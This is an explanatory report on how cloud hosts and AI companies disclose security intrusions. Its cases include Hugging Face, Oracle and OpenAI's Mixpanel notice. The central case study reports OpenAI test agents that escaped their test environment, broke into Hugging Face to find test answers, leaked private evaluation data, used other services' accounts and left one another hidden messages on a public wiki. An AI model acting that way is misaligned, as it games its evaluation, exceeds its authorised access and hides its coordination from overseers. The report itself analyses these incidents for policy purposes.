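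A developer can improve its legal position by asking questions. Staying silent is usually not fraud unless a company has a duty to speak, but knowingly giving a false answer may be. Suppose the developer asks every three months whether any unauthorized person has had credentials that could open its storage. A provider that wanted to hide an intrusion would have to lie or decline to answer, and a sudden refusal would give the developer reason to suspect one.

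### Police warnings, audits and industry sharing

A developer sometimes first learns of a theft from law enforcement. Investigators may find the developer's files on a seized server or see stolen data moving through a network they are already watching. The FBI regularly warns companies in such cases, but it has no general duty to do so, and it may wait if a warning could expose a source. It may also contact the cloud provider first, because the provider owns the machines.

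A developer might also learn of a breach from an audit, though more slowly. Google has an outside auditor update its security reports every year, and Microsoft promises that the reports it gives customers will disclose any material findings. A report might mention a serious failure of access controls months after the event, but it would not normally name the customers affected. Google lets customers carry out their own audits only where privacy law requires it, and may charge for them, so a developer worried only about weights could not insist on one.

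Companies also share information about attacks with one another. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they pass on technical details such as the addresses an intruder used. Sharing is voluntary, and Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in late 2025 before reviving it temporarily. A developer that received an intruder's network addresses could search its own logs for them without knowing the victim's name, but it would find nothing if the intruder had worked only through the provider's control plane.

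The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest cloud providers therefore already have a private channel to some of the developers most likely to have a valuable model stolen, but smaller developers are not part of it.

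Contracts can limit such sharing. CoreWeave's contract with Meta bars it from telling third parties about an incident involving Meta's data without Meta's approval, unless data protection rules require it. This protects Meta's reputation and secrets. But if an intruder reached the storage of three developers whose contracts had similar clauses, CoreWeave would have to warn each one without mentioning the others, and none of them could easily tell that the incidents were connected.

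A provider also has commercial reasons to tell a developer about an intrusion. A developer spending billions of dollars on computing can switch providers, and it would be far angrier to learn of the intrusion from the FBI than from its provider. The provider may also need the developer's help to work out which logins were genuine. Finally, many of the provider's employees will know about a serious intrusion, and any of them might eventually reveal it.

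But a notice can also lead to a lawsuit, frighten other customers and lower the provider's share price. If only the provider has evidence of an intrusion, it may reasonably expect that nobody else will discover it. Some providers also compete with their customers, as Google does with the AI developers that rent its machines. These providers have more to lose if they are accused of letting a rival's model be stolen, which could make them more careful about security but also slower to admit a failure.

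These incentives favor large customers. A provider would probably call its biggest AI customer on day 9, whatever the contract required, because keeping that customer is worth far more than avoiding embarrassment. A startup that pays a few thousand dollars a month could store an equally dangerous model, but losing its business would cost the provider very little.

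## What hosts and AI companies disclosed after real intrusions

Several companies have had to decide what to tell their customers after an intrusion. In the most important recent case, the victim stores models for other developers. No one has confirmed the theft of a customer's private weights in any of the cases below, but they show what companies tell their customers and how they explain not disclosing an intrusion.

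### Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share models and datasets. Much of this material is public, but customers can also keep private files, including weights. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

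| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents are inside Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its own agents may be responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
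| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that its agents also used four accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion three days after it cut off the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens, which are passwords for software, and to review recent activity on their accounts.

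The company did not name a law or contract that might require it to contact anyone. "As required" could mean that it would notify every customer who needed to know, or only those it was legally obliged to tell. Under the narrower reading, a customer whose files contained no personal information might not be notified.

The technical report of 27 July was more precise. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stated there that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The agents had also read some technical records of customers' search queries.

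Those five datasets are the closest parallel to stolen weights in this case. A private set of test answers doesn't identify anyone, and it loses most of its value once it leaks, because models may then have seen the answers before being tested. The owners had good reason to want a quick warning, especially because some of the agents made private data public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these agents copied private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. But breach laws would not normally cover such files unless they contained personal data. Neither the first statement nor the summary of the later report mentions whether Hugging Face had written to the owners.

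On 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, which did not help a developer worried that private weights on the site had been copied. The summary of the later report extends the assurance to all other "customer-facing" models, but that term does not clearly cover a file that only its owner can open. The statement about the five datasets is more useful, because private weights are surely customer content. Its natural reading is that the agents opened no customer's private model. Hugging Face did not say this directly, though, and a developer who relied on the public statements had to wait 11 days for the statement about the datasets.

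Hugging Face could be this specific because it had unusually good evidence. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and matched about 17,600 actions with its own records. The provider in the worked example has no comparable evidence. Even with this evidence, Hugging Face could not rule out everything. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs that investigators reviewed does not prove that nothing was taken.

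The report also needed several corrections, including one to the length of the attack and one to the description of the five datasets. Nobody seems to have suffered from the corrections, and customers could replace their tokens in the meantime. The risk of needing corrections therefore seems a weak reason for a provider to wait until it is sure of the facts.

A customer may hear of an intrusion through a public announcement. On 17 July, after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Hugging Face may have had nothing to report to OpenAI, but a customer that has received no notice cannot tell whether its files are safe or the host is still investigating.

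Contact between the two companies also helped solve the case. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### What counts as the platform

Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents' outside base was an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power. The customer had left the application open to the internet, so anyone who found it could run code there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself,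 and OpenAI later repeated Modal's position in its own report.

Modal's statement was probably right. Its job was to keep customers' environments separate from one another and from its own systems, and no evidence has emerged that this separation failed. But the agents had full control inside the customer's environment. If the customer had kept a model's weights there, the agents could have copied them, and Modal's statement would still have been true.

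The distinction also affects who has to disclose an intrusion. The public cloud contracts discussed earlier mostly promise notice of a breach of the provider's own security, so a provider could say that an intrusion through a customer's mistake is not covered. The customer is supposed to monitor its own application, but a small customer that leaves one open to the internet may not be watching it closely, and the host may be the first to notice unusual traffic.

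The provider in the worked example could not use Modal's argument, because the intruder stole the provider's own administrator credentials. It could if the intruder had instead stolen the password of one of the developer's engineers.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar distinction in its July statement. It called the Hugging Face intrusion a "platform-level compromise" and put its agents' access to four accounts on four other services in a less serious, "account-level" category. The agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two.

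An account-level intrusion can be just as bad for the developer who owns the account, since the intruder may be able to open everything the developer stores there. OpenAI promised to notify "service owners directly", meaning the companies that run the services, so account holders would have to rely on those companies to pass the warning on. In its August report, OpenAI still referred to one of these companies only as "Organization 1", so that company's other customers could not tell from the report that it concerned a service they used.

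In March 2025, someone offered for sale six million records that they said came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle said there had been no breach of Oracle Cloud. The news site BleepingComputer then showed samples to several companies named in them, and the companies confirmed that their information was genuine. The dispute depended on which platform the name "Oracle Cloud" referred to.

In early April, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had privately told some customers that an intruder had stolen old login details. A few days later, Oracle e-mailed customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers" that were not part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service. Oracle said the hacker had obtained no usable passwords because it had encrypted or hashed them (scrambled them so that nobody can simply read them back).

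The security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that Oracle's denial relied on a product name. He said the servers belonged to Oracle Classic, an older cloud service that Oracle also ran. Both sides could therefore be literally correct, but customers' login details were still on the old servers. Beaumont also reported that Oracle at first confirmed the breach to customers only orally. A customer told this way has no document to show its insurer, a regulator or a court, and may later find it hard to prove when it was told.

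An AI developer could have the same problem if its provider moved to a new storage system and left an old backup of the weights behind. The provider could truthfully say that no intruder had entered the new system, even if one had reached the old copy. A contract could prevent this dispute by requiring notice about any system that holds the developer's files, whatever the provider calls it.

### How personal data changes what companies report

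Oracle handled a second intrusion in 2025 differently. Someone entered old servers belonging to Cerner, a medical records company that Oracle had bought, and copied patient records that Cerner held for hospitals. According to BleepingComputer, Oracle learned of the breach around 20 February and wrote to the affected hospitals in March. It would have had until about 21 April to notify them under HIPAA's outer limit of 60 days.

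The hospitals were unhappy with the notices. Some came without Oracle's letterhead, and Oracle left the hospitals to work out whether HIPAA required them to notify patients. But the hospitals did receive written notice within a few weeks. HIPAA clearly applied to the patient records, whereas Oracle could argue that scrambled passwords on an obsolete server did not trigger any duty to notify.

Hugging Face had detected an earlier intrusion in May 2024, when someone gained unauthorized access to Spaces, the part of its site where users run applications. The intruder may have obtained users' "secrets", the passwords and tokens that those applications use to reach other services. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company canceled some tokens, notified the users concerned, and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities.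 Hugging Face did not say how many people the incident might have affected.

Hugging Face warned customers on a suspicion, saying only that someone could have accessed some of the secrets. The provider in the worked example knows roughly as much. A provider can therefore warn customers before it has proof, and Hugging Face does not appear to have suffered much for doing so.

Hugging Face's report to data protection authorities suggests that it thought the GDPR applied or might apply. The company has an office in Paris, and a token linked to a named user's account is probably personal data. In its July 2026 statement, the company mentioned law enforcement but no data protection authority. It may have contacted one without saying so, or may have decided that the initial evidence did not require it to.

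A Hugging Face token can give access to its owner's private models, depending on the token's permissions. Developers who learned from the 2024 warning that someone might have their tokens therefore also had reason to check whether anyone had taken their weights.

OpenAI did not publicly disclose an intrusion it had in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the FBI.

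According to the people who spoke to the newspaper, the executives saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not regard the theft as a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

The first reason follows the logic of the breach laws. No outsider needed to freeze their credit or change a password, and a company does not normally have to announce the theft of its own trade secrets. California's SB 53 would not require a report of the same intrusion today either, since the hacker did not reach any weights and nobody was hurt. The second reason is weaker because it depends on a guess about who the hacker was, and a private individual can sell stolen material to a government.

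A cloud provider could easily adopt OpenAI's first reason for staying silent as its own test. OpenAI already knew about its loss, so its silence affected only outsiders. But a provider that stayed silent because an intruder had taken no personal information from a customer's storage would be hiding the theft from the company that had lost the files.

Two years later, OpenAI published a notice about an intrusion that exposed much less valuable information. Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, discovered in November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November, 16 days after the discovery, it shared the affected dataset, which included users' names and e-mail addresses. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Its *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025)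 says that the incident affected users of its developer service and a limited number of ChatGPT users, and that OpenAI had notified all of them.

Mixpanel told its customer, OpenAI, about the breach, and OpenAI told the people concerned, which is the sequence that breach laws are meant to produce. Mixpanel's first alert came before it had established exactly what the attacker had taken. A storage company could follow the same steps after a theft of weights.

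### Intrusions that nobody reports

The intrusions described so far became public in different ways. Hugging Face announced both of its intrusions. The apparent thief advertised Oracle's data, and people with inside knowledge told a newspaper about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened.

Other episodes emerged only because someone went back through old records. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed access tokens in May, two months before the main intrusion. In September, CNA's *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, cited researchers who said the agents had also searched the site itself for weaknesses in May.

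That month, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a public wiki to leave one another messages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and followed "a traditional security incident response playbook", which included telling the victim and the public. It had classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend, and considered it similar to examples it had already published. OpenAI accepted that its practices for disclosing misalignment needed to expand.

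A website's owner would care more about what happened to the site than about which OpenAI team was handling it. A cloud provider could make a similar choice by recording an intrusion as a failed login or a configuration error, and its staff might then never ask whether they had to notify a customer.

OpenAI's report also shows why it is hard to decide when a company knows something. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, but in early July the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not understand how important this was. Even under HIPAA, which treats a company as knowing what any of its employees knows, one engineer at a provider with tens of thousands of employees could have seen the evidence while the legal department honestly believes there is nothing to report.

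OpenAI kept notifying outsiders for more than two months. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September about evidence of a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had previously disclosed. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of affected parties. Breach laws impose duties on the company that holds the data, so they did not clearly require OpenAI, whose agents were the intruders, to notify these victims. Political pressure and the risk of lawsuits may have influenced OpenAI more than these laws did.

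No one can tell from these cases how often hosts find an intruder and don't report it. If ten hosts had found intruders near customers' weights last year and none had reported it, the public record would be the same as it is now. Surveys of security staff might give a rough idea, but employees bound by confidentiality agreements would have reason not to answer.

Thefts of weights are probably harder to detect than most data thefts, because a government or competitor that copies a model to run it privately has no need to advertise it. A criminal who steals login details has to advertise them to find buyers, and stolen card numbers eventually appear in fraudulent purchases.
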